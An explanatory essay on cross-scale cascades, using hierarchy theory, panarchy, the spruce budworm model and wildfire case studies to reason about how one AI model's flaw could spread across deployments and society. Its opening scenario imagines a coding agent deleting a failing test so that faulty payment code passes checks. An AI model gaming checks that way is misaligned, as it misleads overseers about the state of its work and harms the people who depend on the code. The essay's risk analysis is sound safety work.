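# Cross-scale cascades: how the failure of one AI model can become harm across an AI ecosystem

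## What is a cross-scale cascade, and why do most failures stay small?

A cross-scale cascade is a change at one scale of a system that causes larger or different changes at another scale. The idea comes from ecology. A pest can multiply in a few stands of trees, spread until it strips a regional forest, and force the sawmills that depend on the forest to close. Something similar could happen in AI because one model now runs inside many products, and because AI agents work alongside other agents. Agents are programs in which a model takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages, instead of only answering. A fault in one model or agent usually stays where it began, but occasionally it may grow into harm across many companies or across society.

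Ecologists have two bodies of theory about cross-scale cascades. Hierarchy theory, which goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon in the 1960s, mostly explains why disturbances stay small. Panarchy, a later theory of nested cycles of growth, collapse and renewal, mostly concerns disturbances that spread to larger scales. Few people have applied either theory to AI, so claims about AI based on them are inferences, and are less well supported than the ecological claims.

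### One flaw at four scales

Suppose a company trains a coding model that sometimes deletes a test when the test keeps failing. At this point the flaw is only a tendency, appearing in perhaps one run in a thousand. A software firm then uses the model in a group of agents that maintain a small library for processing payments. An agent deletes the test that guarded against double charges, and a faulty version of the library passes the firm's checks. The firm publishes it on a public code repository, and several thousand other projects fetch the update automatically. By the end of the week, shops are charging customers twice, two banks have suspended card payments as a precaution, and people who have never used an AI product cannot buy groceries. Months later, a legislature passes a law on automated code changes that forces every developer to work differently.

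The failure here changes in kind as well as in size as it spreads. A tendency leads to a missing test, then a bad package, then a payments failure, and finally a law. *Resilience and regime shifts* (Kinzig, Ryan and colleagues, 2006) describes the same pattern in farming regions. Its model has ecological thresholds for a patch of land, economic ones for a farm or landscape, and sociocultural ones for a region. Crossing one threshold tends to cause others to be crossed, and the region often ends up in a state that is worse than the old one and very hard to leave.

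Most flaws of this sort never reach the grocery shop, because a colleague notices them when reading the change, the repository's scanner flags them, or a bank's own tests catch them. If three such barriers each stop nine flaws in ten and fail independently, one flaw in a thousand gets through all three. But if the firm's reviewer and the repository's scanner both run on the same model, a flaw that gets past one will probably get past the other, so well over one in a thousand will get through.

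Four scales are enough to follow the story. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Scale | What it consists of | Typical speed | Who can act there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One trained model | Outputs in seconds; new versions in weeks or months | The developer |
| Deployment | One product, company system or group of agents that runs on a model | Actions in seconds to hours; new settings in hours or days | The firm that operates it, and its users |
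| Platform | A service that many deployments share, such as a model provider, a cloud, a code repository or a social network | Distribution in minutes; new policies in weeks | The platform's owner |
| Society | Markets, public institutions and the people who depend on them | Laws and habits in months or years; panics in hours | Legislatures, regulators, courts, insurers |

Size here means how many people and systems one change can touch. The table also shows that every scale has more than one speed and that the scales are not strictly nested. A cell belongs to one tissue, but a single model can be part of ten thousand deployments, so a flaw in the model is already in all of them and does not have to spread from one to the next.

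### How failures connect

That last possibility looks like a cascade but calls for a different remedy. *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales*, an analysis of 30 kinds of regime shift (a large, abrupt and lasting change in how a system works), distinguishes it from two kinds of real dependence. In a domino effect, one failure makes another more likely, but the second doesn't make the first more likely. For example, the deleted test leads to double charges, but double charges don't cause tests to be deleted. In a hidden feedback, two failures make each other more likely, but someone who studied only one of them would not see the loop. For example, complaints about double charges might swamp the library's maintainers, who then hand more of the repairs to agents, which delete more tests.

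A shared driver is a common cause that makes several systems fail together, even though none of them affects the others. A drought can ruin the harvest in two valleys that have no contact, and a bad model update can break a hundred products at once. Cutting the links between those products would not prevent these failures.

The 30 regime shifts give some idea of how common real dependence might be. About 45% of the possible pairs had at least one plausible domino effect or hidden feedback between them. These links come from causal diagrams, not from observed cascades.

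A shallow lake illustrates the remaining terms. The algae are a fast variable, which can change within days. The phosphorus in the mud is a slow variable, which builds up over decades and limits how much algae can grow. For years, more phosphorus makes the water only slightly greener. Then the lake reaches a threshold, a point past which a different process takes over and the rate of change jumps. The algae shade out the plants that held the mud in place, the loose mud releases more phosphorus, and the lake turns murky. This change from one state to another is a regime shift. If it happens at a phosphorus level of 100, on some arbitrary scale, bringing the level back to 95 may do nothing, and the plants may return only at 40. Ecologists use the word hysteresis for this need to push conditions back well past the point of collapse before the old state returns.

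Walker and Meyers (2004), in *Thresholds in Ecological and Social–Ecological Systems*, began a database of such cases. However, *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a 2026 review, repeats a warning from the ecologist Vasilis Dakos and colleagues that some regime shifts, unlike the lake's, involve no true tipping point. For AI, a plausible slow variable is the number of people at a firm who could still do the work without agents. This number can fall for years without anyone noticing, and it determines how bad an outage will be, but nobody knows whether it has a threshold.

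Connectivity is how easily a change passes from one unit to another. Modularity is how strongly the links between units cluster into separate groups. A forest divided into blocks by firebreaks can have high connectivity within each block and still lose only one block to a fire.

### The watchmakers

The explanation for why most failures stay small begins with modularity, and the classic account is Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon describes two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers phoning. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so an unfinished one falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer a call. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and ten of the larger units into a watch.

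If each part added carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus completes a watch he has started with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 times in 100,000. Hora completes a ten-part unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. He needs 111 such units per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he loses only about five parts' worth of work per interruption, while Tempus loses about a hundred. Simon multiplied the ratios and concluded that Tempus needs around 4,000 times as long per watch.

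That figure is a little too high, because it counts the work Hora loses but not the units he finishes. The expected number of steps to add *n* parts in a row without interruption is (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01. This gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. The factor of two doesn't affect the argument, and Simon warned against treating the numbers as a serious estimate for biology.

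Simon argued that so many complex things consist of parts within parts because systems with stable intermediate parts are the ones that have had time to evolve. Stable parts also limit how much is lost when a system fails. Simon's own example is Alexander's empire, which broke up when Alexander died into some of the large political units from which he had assembled it.

In the parable, interruptions come from outside and Hora's finished units are always sound. His design gives no protection against a badly designed part, which matters for AI. Simon observed that hierarchic systems usually contain only a few kinds of subsystem, repeated many times. This makes them easy to describe, but it also means that a defect in one kind of unit is present in every copy. An AI model that thousands of firms build on is one of these repeated units.

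### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon introduced near-decomposability to describe systems that, unlike the watches, keep changing. It means that links are strong within parts and weak between them. He pictured a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out after several hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

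A smaller example has two groups of two units each. Within a group, the difference between the units shrinks to about 37% of its size every hour. Between the groups, the difference in averages takes two weeks to shrink that much. All four units start at zero, and then one jumps to 100. Five hours later, both units in its group are at about 50, and the other group has risen by less than half a point. The other group is still below 2 after a full day and reaches about 16 after two weeks. After six weeks, all four units are close to 25.

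So from the first few hours to about the end of the first week, the disturbance is plainly visible in one group but has barely affected the other. Anyone who acts during that time is dealing with a local problem. Simon's general result is that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their aggregate behaviour. This is why one thermometer per room is enough once the cubicles' temperatures have settled.

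This result justifies single-scale analysis, meaning safety work that tests or monitors only one scale, most often the model. If the parts of a system are nearly separate, studying one of them alone loses little. Simon thought many systems qualify. In chemistry, the bonds that hold a molecule together have energies of roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another have about 10. In a firm, people mostly deal with a few colleagues in their own department. Simon admitted an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy, so an economy is nearly decomposable only if one treats consumption separately.

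Unlike most AI failures, heat thins out as it spreads, so the original 100 ends up as 25 in each unit. A faulty package or a malicious instruction can reach its thousandth destination at full strength. When a failure copies itself, weak links delay the spread but may not reduce the final damage. The outcome then depends on the reproduction number, which is the average number of further units to which one affected unit passes the failure, and on whether somebody uses the delay to bring that number below one.

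### Slow levels above fast ones

Allen and Starr brought Simon's ideas into ecology in *Hierarchy* (1982). In *A hierarchical concept of ecosystems*, O'Neill, Deangelis and colleagues (1986) based their account on the idea that organisation results from differences in the rates of processes. On this view, higher levels change more slowly than lower ones. For example, leaves respond to a passing cloud within minutes, a tree grows over years, and the mix of species in a forest changes over centuries. Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, reconstruct the reasoning that high-level behaviour must be slower than low-level interactions because it consists of many of them added together.

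A slow system filters out much of a fast disturbance. If the system takes time τ to respond and something pushes it back and forth at angular frequency ω, it moves only 1/√(1 + ω²τ²) as far as it would under a steady push. That fraction is about 10% when ωτ is 10 and about 71% when ωτ is 1. This is why one day's weather has little effect on a forest's mix of species.

The filter removes only pushes that cancel out over time. A push that always goes in the same direction adds up and eventually moves the slow system all the way.

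Influence also runs downwards, because slow levels constrain fast ones. The P2P Foundation's *Hierarchy Theory* separates what lower levels make possible from what higher levels allow. For example, physics would permit many different numbers of fingers, but the biology of mammals permits five. In an organisation, a yearly budget constrains daily spending in the same way. The budget changes so slowly that the people doing the spending have to treat it as fixed on any particular day.

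### When containment fails

On this account, failures stop staying small when links between parts grow stronger, when different levels start to run at similar speeds, or when somebody removes a constraint. Hierarchy theorists did not have AI in mind, so what follows about agents is inference.

The effect of stronger links is the easiest to quantify. If the link between the two groups is a hundred times stronger, the gap between them shrinks to 37% of its original size in about three and a half hours instead of two weeks, and all four units stand at 25 by the end of the first day. The units themselves haven't changed, but there is no longer a week in which someone could treat the disturbance as local. The effect can also be sudden. *Extreme events in multilayer, interdependent complex networks and control* models a network with several layers that may share nodes. The probability of a system-wide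 extreme event could jump from 0 to 100% as the chance of sharing passed a critical value, but only when the number of layers was fairly large.

AI agents probably strengthen links, for a reason that Simon's paper suggests. He attributed the sparse links of human society to the fact that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time. An operator, though, can run ten thousand copies of an agent, each exchanging messages with a different partner at the same moment. Simon also noted that telephone wires allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances, so that closeness in space matters less. For software agents, it hardly matters at all. But an operator can also confine an agent to one folder and one correspondent, which gives it weaker links than almost any employee has. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on how firms connect their agents. The large services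 that many deployments share look rather like Simon's exception for consumption, and AI supply chains do not appear to be modular.

Agents act in minutes and institutions act in months, so their speeds have moved further apart rather than converging. Institutions this much slower than agents will average out errors that cancel. A naive reading of hierarchy theory would suggest that they average out everything agents do, but errors that all lean the same way accumulate. An agent that takes one action a minute takes about 130,000 in ninety days, and a regulator who needs ninety days to respond would face the accumulated effect of any such errors among them.

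The timescales converge lower down, between deployments and platforms. When people wrote and installed software by hand, a fault in one firm's product might take weeks to reach others, and someone at the platform had time to read about it. Where agents publish a package and other agents install it, deployment and platform both change within minutes. In the filter, ωτ falls towards 1 and most of the disturbance passes through. AI agents therefore seem to meet the condition between deployments and platforms, while between agents and legislatures the problem is delay.

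The remaining condition, the removal of constraints, depends most on people's choices. A slow institution can constrain a fast agent if its rule is already in force and a fast system enforces it. A board may need three months to decide that no agent can delete a database without a person's approval, but after that the permission system will block each unapproved attempt in milliseconds. A rule the institution has not yet made cannot constrain an agent, however strict it will be.

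Human staff type slowly, go home at night and hesitate before doing something odd. None of these was a rule, but they limited how much damage one bad instruction could do before somebody noticed. A firm that replaces those people with agents removes that limit without deciding to. The agents then meet this condition fully if no explicit limit has been added, but may not meet it at all if the operator has set narrow permissions and spending caps.

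### Are the scales really there?

All of this assumes that systems have levels, which some philosophers and ecologists doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) lists twelve levels that commonly appear in the literature, from the atom to the biosphere. Potochnik and McGill argue that nature is not so neatly layered. Ecosystems contain populations, but also loose waste molecules that matter a great deal. One organism can affect another through a molecule, such as a pheromone, or by eating it whole. Processes also don't always get slower at higher levels. An entire ecosystem can collapse suddenly, while a new complex of genes may need thousands of generations to evolve.

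Simon himself acknowledged that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. People would then find hierarchy everywhere because it is the only kind of complexity they can follow. He left open whether complex systems really are hierarchic or only appear so because we miss the others, though he thought the evolutionary argument for real hierarchy gave at least half the truth. Allen and Starr went further and preferred to treat hierarchies as constructions of the observer.

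The doubt is fair, but the account of containment requires only that links be stronger in some places than in others and that processes run at different speeds, and people can measure both. Potochnik and McGill themselves propose keeping scale, which is continuous, and speaking of "quasi levels" wherever a difference in scale matters. They cite two bird species whose numbers move in opposite directions at a scale of 10 metres, because the birds compete for nest sites, but move together at a scale of 10 kilometres, because both species like coniferous forest. Both patterns are real, so an ecologist who looked at only one scale would get the relationship between the species wrong.

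Model, deployment, platform and society are quasi levels in this sense. They are useful because different people can do different things at each. For example, a developer can retrain a model, and a repository's owner can withdraw a package. If measurements showed that failures pass between two deployments as easily as they pass within one, the boundary between those deployments would not contain failures, and a safety plan that relied on it would not work. The critics' point about rates also holds. A bank run is a change in society and can be over in an afternoon, so the assumption that the largest scale changes slowly needs to be checked for each kind of harm.

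## What does panarchy claim, and has it been tested?

Hierarchy theory treats the slow upper levels of a system as a nearly fixed background to the fast ones. Panarchy adds that the slow levels also change over time. A forest ages and a company settles into its habits, so a small shock that does nothing in one decade may bring down the whole system in another. The ecologist C. S. Holling proposed the core of the theory, the adaptive cycle, in 1986, after years of work on managed ecosystems. *Understanding the Complexity of Economic, Ecological, and Social Systems* (Holling, 2001) introduced the wider theory to other scientists, and the book *Panarchy*, edited by Lance Gunderson and Holling, followed in 2002.

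### The adaptive cycle

The cycle has four phases, which can be seen in a forest. In the growth phase, pioneer plants take over open ground. In the conservation phase, large trees hold most of the nutrients and little changes for a long time. In the release phase, a fire, a drought or an insect outbreak quickly breaks up this structure. In the reorganisation phase, the soil captures the freed nutrients, seedlings compete for space, and the old forest may grow back or something else may replace it. The first two phases, called the "front loop", are supposed to be slow, and the last two, called the "back loop", are supposed to be fast.

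*The adaptive cycle* (Sundstrom and Allen, 2019) defines three properties that change during the cycle. Potential is the stock of resources and options that a system has built up. Connectedness is how much the system's parts respond to one another instead of directly to outside conditions. Resilience is how much disturbance the system can absorb without moving into another regime. During the front loop, potential and connectedness rise while resilience falls. For example, an old forest is rich in timber, but the crowns of its trees touch, so a fire that would have died out in a clearing can spread across it.

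Proponents do not fully agree on whether resilience recovers by the end of the release phase. It does in the original drawing of the cycle, but not in a version that Burkhard and colleagues redrew in 2011, which Sundstrom and Allen also show.

In a panarchy's nested cycles, "revolt" occurs when a small, fast cycle upsets a larger, slower one. This is most likely when the larger system is in its conservation phase and the smaller cycles are synchronized, so that many of them collapse together. "Remember" is influence in the opposite direction, in which a large, slow cycle shapes the renewal of a smaller one. For example, after a fire clears one stand of trees, the surrounding forest supplies the seed.

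A system can also get stuck. In a poverty trap, potential, connectedness and resilience are all low, and too little is left to rebuild with. In a rigidity trap, all three are high, and there is no room to try anything new. In the usual examples of rigidity traps, people have replaced natural resilience with something expensive, such as levees or chemical pest control. This explains the apparent contradiction with the claim that mature, connected systems have low resilience.

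### The spruce budworm

The best-known case behind these ideas is the eastern spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats fir and spruce needles. It is scarce for decades and then multiplies several hundredfold within a few years. According to the course page *A model of an Outbreak*, outbreaks around 1910, 1940 and 1970 stripped 10, 25 and 55 million hectares.

Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, described the budworm with one equation:

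dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − bB²/(a² + B²)

B is the number of larvae per acre, and dB/dt is how fast that number changes per year. The first term is growth. When food is plentiful and nothing eats the larvae, they grow at rate r, about 1.52 per year, which is a 4.6-fold increase each year. K is the number of larvae the foliage can feed. The second term is the number of larvae birds eat, which is at most b per acre per year, about 43,200, and half that when the density of larvae is a.

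The squared terms describe how birds learn. When larvae are rare, birds look for other food and find a budworm only by accident. As larvae become common, birds start to search for them. When larvae are very common, the birds are full and don't eat the extra ones. So the risk to each larva is highest at density a and lower on either side of it.

As the forest grows, so do K, the number of larvae per acre it can feed, and a, the number per acre at which birds begin to notice them. Doubling the branch area doubles K, and it also doubles a because birds search branch by branch. K is about 335 larvae per branch and a is about 1.11. The birds' total appetite, b, doesn't grow with the forest because territory limits the number of birds.

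To find the densities at which the budworm population stays constant, set dB/dt to zero, divide by B, and measure density in units of a, so that x = B/a. This gives

R(1 − x/Q) = x/(1 + x²), with R = ar/b and Q = K/a.

The left side is the growth rate per larva, a straight line that starts at R and reaches zero at Q. The right side is the death rate per larva, a curve that peaks at ½ when x is 1. Q stays at about 302 as the forest grows, because K and a grow together. R rises with branch area, from near zero among seedlings to 0.994 in a mature forest.

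In a young forest the line starts below the top of the hump and crosses it three times. The lowest crossing is stable, because a few extra larvae attract more birds. The highest is also stable, because there the budworm runs out of food. The middle crossing is a tipping point: below it the birds win, and above it the budworm escapes. With the field-based values, the densities in larvae per branch are:

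| Branch area, as a share of a mature forest's | Low state | Tipping point | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 11 | 324 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 3.4 | 331 |
| 45% | 0.68 | 1.8 | 333 |
| 60% | none | none | 333 |

The number of caterpillars changes little between the first row and the third, staying below one per branch. But the jump in numbers needed to start an outbreak falls from a hundredfold to threefold. When R reaches about 0.502, at roughly half of the mature branch area, the low state and the tipping point merge and disappear, and an outbreak no longer needs a trigger. Birds still slow the budworm down, however, and Ludwig and colleagues found that its numbers take some years to rise noticeably, so the forest looks healthy during that time even though its low-pest state no longer exists.

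Reversing the shift takes a much larger change in R. In this equation, the high state disappears only when R falls to about 0.013, which means the forest has little more than 1% of its mature branch area.

### Why spraying can prolong the danger

Ludwig and colleagues added an energy reserve for the trees. Call it E, as a share of its maximum. The reserve regrows at a rate of 0.92 × E(1 − E) per year, and each larva per branch drains 0.00195 of it per year. For the trees to hold steady against L larvae per branch, the two must balance:

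E(1 − E) = 0.00212 × L

The left side cannot exceed ¼, so the trees can withstand at most about 118 larvae per branch. An unchecked outbreak approaches 335, so the trees decline, the budworm runs out of food, and a young forest grows up in which birds control the budworm again.

Suppose that spraying holds the larvae at 100 per branch. E then settles at about 0.7, and branch area at about 70% of a mature forest's. The trees survive, as intended. But birds can keep the budworm scarce only when branch area is below about 50%, so the spraying preserves the conditions in which the budworm escapes their control. If the spraying stops, the outbreak resumes at full strength.

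Ludwig and colleagues matched this result to the "perpetual outbreak" that followed insecticide spraying in New Brunswick. In panarchy's terms, this is a rigidity trap. Another course page, *Ordinary differential equations*, reports that $95 million was spent on insecticides between 1952 and 1976, and that the forests were back in an "explosive" state at the end of that period.

The model leaves out much, including disease and any build-up of parasites during an outbreak. It covers only one outbreak because it has no equation for new trees. Ludwig and colleagues did not check it directly against forests. They took their detailed values largely from a bigger simulation built on decades of field data, used that simulation as a stand-in for the real world, and compared their results with it. Encouragingly, rough guesses of the kind an experienced biologist could make gave similar values: 50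 to 300 for Q, and 1.07 to 3.84 for R in a mature forest.

*Fast and slow advances toward a deeper integration of theory and empiricism* (Abbott, Ji and colleagues, 2019) calls the budworm paper a foundational reference on insect management and on alternative stable states. The budworm paper deserves that standing because it shows how slow growth can remove a stable state that a fast population depends on. It is weaker evidence for panarchy as a whole. Holling worked on the budworm before he proposed the adaptive cycle, so the case helped to suggest the theory and can't also be an independent test of it. The equation also has no term for connectedness, and it doesn't require other systems to go through the same four phases.

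### What the tests have found

Independent tests are scarce. For a review also called *Panarchy*, Rocha, Luvuno and colleagues (2020) read and coded 42 papers, most of them highly cited, and ran a topic analysis on 2,177 abstracts. About half of the 42 were conceptual or used panarchy only as a metaphor, and many had no method or research question that the reviewers could identify. Of the 22 empirical cases, 77% were qualitative, and most examined events whose outcome was already known. Four in five papers used the adaptive cycle, while the traps received much less attention.

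Rocha and colleagues admit that their sample of highly cited papers may over-represent reviews and concept pieces. But they had no reason to be unfair to the theory, since Garry Peterson, one of them, had helped write the 2002 book. Their most damaging finding for practical use is that nobody had a reliable way to tell which phase a system is in or how likely it is to enter the next one. Phases are easier to assign in hindsight, because a historian who knows that a state collapsed can always label the years before as its conservation phase.

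zu Castell and Schrenk (2020), in *Computing the adaptive cycle*, tried to replace this kind of labelling with measurement. They start from time series, such as the yearly cover of each plant species in a plot. For every pair of series they estimate transfer entropy, the extent to which the past of one improves a forecast of the other beyond what the other's own past already gives. The result is a network in which T(J→I) is the information passing from J to I, and T is the total. Potential and connectedness are then sums over all the links:

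Potential = −Σ T(J→I) log[T(J→I)/T]

Connectedness = Σ T(J→I) log[T(J→I) × T / (T(J,out) × T(I,in))]

T(J,out) is the total flow out of J, and T(I,in) is the total flow into I. Potential is high when a lot of information flows and spreads over many links. Connectedness is zero if every unit passes equal amounts to every unit, and equals potential if each unit passes information to exactly one other. Resilience is computed from the eigenvalues of matrices that describe the network, and is meant to measure how easily the network would fall apart.

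They applied this to a simulated community of 24 genotypes, to the economies of Germany, Greece and Italy between 2004 and 2015, and to a prairie plot in Kansas that researchers burned every third year. In all three, connectedness and resilience mostly moved in opposite directions, as expected. They did not find that the back loop is generally shorter than the front loop, which counts against one of the theory's few quantitative predictions. They concluded that the length of each phase depends on how the system interacts with its surroundings. The length of the back loop matters to anyone who hopes to reuse the theory, because a short one would leave little time to influence what grows back.

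The positive results are less secure than they look, at least outside the simulation. The Kansas plot had 39 species, so there were 1,482 possible directed links, which zu Castell and Schrenk estimated from six yearly surveys at a time, with extra points interpolated between them. At the 5% significance level they used, about 74 links would appear by chance even if no species affected any other. The plot also broke down in 2013, a year before the planned burn, and resilience did not recover as the theory predicts. They attribute the early breakdown to drought, which may well be right, but agreement with the cycle is weaker evidence for the theory if every departure from it can be explained.

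*Quantifying the adaptive cycle* (Angeler, Allen and colleagues, 2015) did better in one respect, by setting out three predictions and testing them on plankton blooms from 1994 to 2011. The data supported all three. But plankton bloom and die back with the seasons, so we would expect some sort of cycle whether or not panarchy is true.

### Is it more than a metaphor?

Sundstrom and Allen give the fullest defence. They argue that the cycle of growth, conservation, collapse and renewal arises inside any complex system that organises itself and evolves, so it should appear almost everywhere. Much of their support comes from other fields. In one simulated ecosystem, changes in the links between species drove repeated growth and collapse. They also cite archaeologists' descriptions of states that consolidate, expand and dissolve, and a few companies that grow very quickly, dominate for decades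 and then fail.

These parallels show that growth followed by collapse is common, which few people would deny, but not that falling resilience and rising connectedness caused the collapses. That causal claim is the part of the theory that would be useful. A company, for example, can fail because a rival had a better product. Sundstrom and Allen acknowledge a "lack of empirical evidence demonstrating adaptive cycles in real data", with a couple of exceptions, including the plankton work. They also stress that systems need not pass through the phases in a fixed order, which is probably realistic but makes the theory harder to refute.

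The paper's proposals are more valuable than its survey. It proposes that researchers identify the scales at which a system is organised and measure each one separately. It also predicts that the sizes of disturbances should not follow a power law after a collapse, but should increasingly do so as the system matures. In a power law, small events are very common and large ones are rare but not negligible. The paper also suggests that frequent small collapses protect the whole system, because a patch that has just burned has no fuel to carry the next fire. These proposals can be tested and could prove false, which makes them a better basis for research than the figure-eight diagram.

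Research since 2020 has mostly focused on measurement. *Measuring system resilience through a comparison of information- and flow-based network analyses* (2024) compares measures based on information with measures based on physical flows. *Novelty, variability, and resilience* (2025) uses network indices to identify the phases of a marine ecosystem under pressure. Using the cycle to classify observations does not test whether the cycle exists, so better indices alone will not settle that question.

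Resilience can also be measured without panarchy's cycle. In *Modeling social resilience*, Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2023) measure it in teams and other small organisations by combining robustness (how well the structure withstands a shock) with adaptivity (how many options for change it has). They calculate both from ongoing records of who interacts with whom, instead of waiting for a collapse. An operator can log the messages between AI agents, so this method looks easier to apply to groups of them than panarchy's phases.

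### The same job at several scales

One idea from the same group of ecologists is much easier to test. In *Ecological Resilience, Biodiversity, and Scale*, Peterson, Allen and Holling (1998) proposed that a system is resilient when different species do overlapping jobs at one scale and species that operate at other scales do those jobs too. Species that look redundant may be a reserve. If a disturbance wipes out every species doing a job at one scale, species working at larger or smaller scales can still do it.

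The budworm's predators show how this might work. Early estimates counted only birds that feed in trees, such as warblers, and found that they could eat between 20,000 and 36,000 larvae per acre per year. Later work added juncos, grosbeaks and other birds that normally nest on the ground, some of which are larger and search differently, and raised the figure to 43,200. If everything else in the model stays the same, removing the additional birds means the low-pest state is lost at between 23% and 42% of mature branch area, instead of about 50%. The additional birds looked unimportant because their numbers don't increase during an outbreak, but they may delay that loss by years.

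A researcher can count the species that perform a particular function at each scale before a disturbance, then compare recovery afterwards, without having to decide which phase of the adaptive cycle the forest was in.

### Hypotheses for AI

The claim that the AI industry is in its conservation phase cannot currently be tested, because nobody can identify a system's phase from live data. Some narrower claims can be tested. They are inferences from ecology, and the ecological evidence behind them is uneven.

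The budworm model suggests a hypothesis about code review. Suppose a firm's reviewers can catch only so many faults a week while the volume of agent-written code keeps growing. If agents copy faults from existing code into new code, faults should stay rare up to some volume, then jump, and stay common even after the firm cuts the volume to just below that point. If agents don't copy faults, a backlog can still build up, but it should clear once the volume falls. A firm could test which is happening by reducing the volume and checking whether the faults go away. I expect that many ordinary bugs would.

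Filters that block most instances of a flaw without removing it are similar to spraying. The longer such a filter runs while a firm adds more agents, the more damage may follow when it fails. Researchers could test this hypothesis in a simulated company by switching the filter off after different periods. If the damage does not depend on how long the filter had been running, the comparison with spraying is wrong.

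A test of revolt would check whether the same planted fault spreads further when deployments update at the same time than when they stagger their updates. The number and strength of the links between deployments would have to be equal in both cases, since hierarchy theory already predicts that stronger links spread failures further. If small collapses protect the whole, then among platforms of similar size and use, those with frequent small failures should have fewer large ones. This prediction is riskier, because frequent small failures may simply be a sign of poor engineering, and it is quite plausible that platforms with more of them also have more large failures.

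The cross-scale hypothesis is perhaps the easiest to test. An experiment could use a fixed number of checks for malicious packages, and either put them all in one deployment or divide them between the model, the deployment and the platform. If Peterson and colleagues' idea applies to AI ecosystems, the divided checks should stop more of the packages, especially after an attacker has disabled every check at one scale. Within each arrangement, the checks must use different methods from one another. Otherwise the experiment would measure the benefit of variety, which a firm could get without spreading its checks across scales.

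## How do small disturbances become regional collapses in nature?

A spreading disturbance is easier to study than the phases of panarchy's cycle, because an observer can ask what is driving it at each moment. *Cross-scale interactions, nonlinearities, and forecasting catastrophic events* (Peters, Pielke and colleagues, 2004) builds a framework around that question. It describes wildfires, spreading deserts and epidemics as passing through up to four stages, each driven by a different process.

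### Four stages, three thresholds

A wildfire may start when lightning ignites a tree (stage 1). If the tree stands alone, the fire usually burns itself out. If enough fuel is close by, the fire crosses a first threshold and spreads through the surrounding patch (stage 2), at a speed that depends on the trees, the other fuel and the local weather. Where fuel also connects the patch to its neighbours, the fire crosses a second threshold and moves from patch to patch (stage 3). It crosses a third threshold when it is large enough to change the weather around it, which is known as a blow-up (stage 4). Hot air rises, cooler air rushes in, and the resulting wind brings oxygen to the flames and drives them forward, while burning material lands ahead of the front.

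Peters and colleagues put the four stages into one equation, given here with slightly simpler symbols:

dY/dt = g(I, E₁) + f(Y, E₂) + D(Y, E₃) + c(Y, E₄)

Y is the area that has changed state, such as the hectares burned, and dY/dt is how fast that area grows. Each E stands for the outside conditions that affect its term, such as wind or drought, and I stands for conditions inside the area.

- The first term, g, is the rate at which new disturbances start. It doesn't contain Y, because lightning strikes no more often when ten thousand hectares have burned than when ten have.
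- The second, f, is growth within a patch, which depends on how much of the patch is already alight.
- D is spread between patches, which depends on where they lie and how well fuel connects them.
- The last term, c, is the feedback with broad-scale forces, such as the wind that a fire creates.

Because f, D and c all contain Y, the change can amplify itself in any of the last three stages. As Y grows, the terms further to the right become dominant, and each such shift marks a threshold.

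The equation is a sketch whose functions Peters and colleagues did not specify or fit to data, so nobody can use it to calculate when a particular fire will blow up. Some disturbances also don't need all four terms. Smallpox could die out in poorly connected communities before it went much further. SARS spread around the world by air travel, probably without any important feedback from larger forces such as the weather.

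### Two fires in Colorado

The South Canyon Fire, on Storm King Mountain in 1994, burned 856 hectares in 74 hours. The Hayman Fire of 2002 burned 24,351 hectares in 31 hours, almost 70 times as fast on average. Peters and colleagues found that both fires spread slowly at first through patchy surface fuel, sped up when they reached continuous fuel, and finally blew up. The South Canyon blow-up brought a sudden shift in the wind, and 14 firefighters died. A fire can therefore reach the most dangerous stage while it is still fairly small.

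The Hayman Fire shows how abrupt the change can be. On the morning after it started, USDA Forest Service (2003) records put it at 1,000 to 1,200 acres (at most about 490 hectares). At the same average pace, it would have burned fewer than 1,500 hectares over the next 24 hours, but it burned about 24,000 hectares that day. Crews evacuated people from its path, but Forest Service investigators found that no firefighting was possible in front of it. The wind dropped and the air became more humid the following afternoon.

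The weather also contributed. According to the USDA Forest Service's *Hayman Fire Case Study*, a dry and windy weather system had already created ideal burning conditions, and the fire started exactly where those conditions would help it spread. Its rapid run therefore combined a feedback (the fire made wind) with an outside force (the wind was already strong). The fire's speed alone cannot show how much each contributed.

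### A grassland that became shrubland

The same kind of change can take most of a century. Peters and colleagues used field surveys, aerial photographs and a satellite image to follow 942 hectares of the Chihuahuan Desert in southern New Mexico between 1915 and 2003. Over that time, mesquite shrubs replaced black grama grass.

*Cross–Scale Interactions and Changing Pattern–Process Relationships*, by Peters, Bestelmeyer and Turner, explains how the dominant process changes as shrubs replace dry grassland. At first, it is competition between grass and shrubs. Heavy grazing weakens the grass and lets shrubs establish themselves, but slowly, because seedlings rarely survive in the dry climate. Once there are enough shrubs, livestock and small animals carry their seeds into neighbouring grassland. The spread then depends mainly on seed movement and can accelerate sharply. As bare ground opens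 up over large areas, wind erosion becomes the dominant process. It strips soil from the remaining grassland, and competition and seed supply then have little effect on how much grass survives.

In the final stage, the change in vegetation alters the regional climate, because bare ground reflects more sunlight than grass does. The 942-hectare site in New Mexico is too small to do that by itself, so it is a good example of only the earlier stages. Peters and colleagues cite the Sahara as evidence of the climate feedback.

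### Why remedies stop working

Removing cattle early gives the grass a chance to outcompete the shrubs. Removing them thirty years later may achieve almost nothing, because by then the wind removes the soil with or without cattle. Peters and colleagues think many failures of livestock management happen because the remedy addresses the process that started the damage after a different process has taken over.

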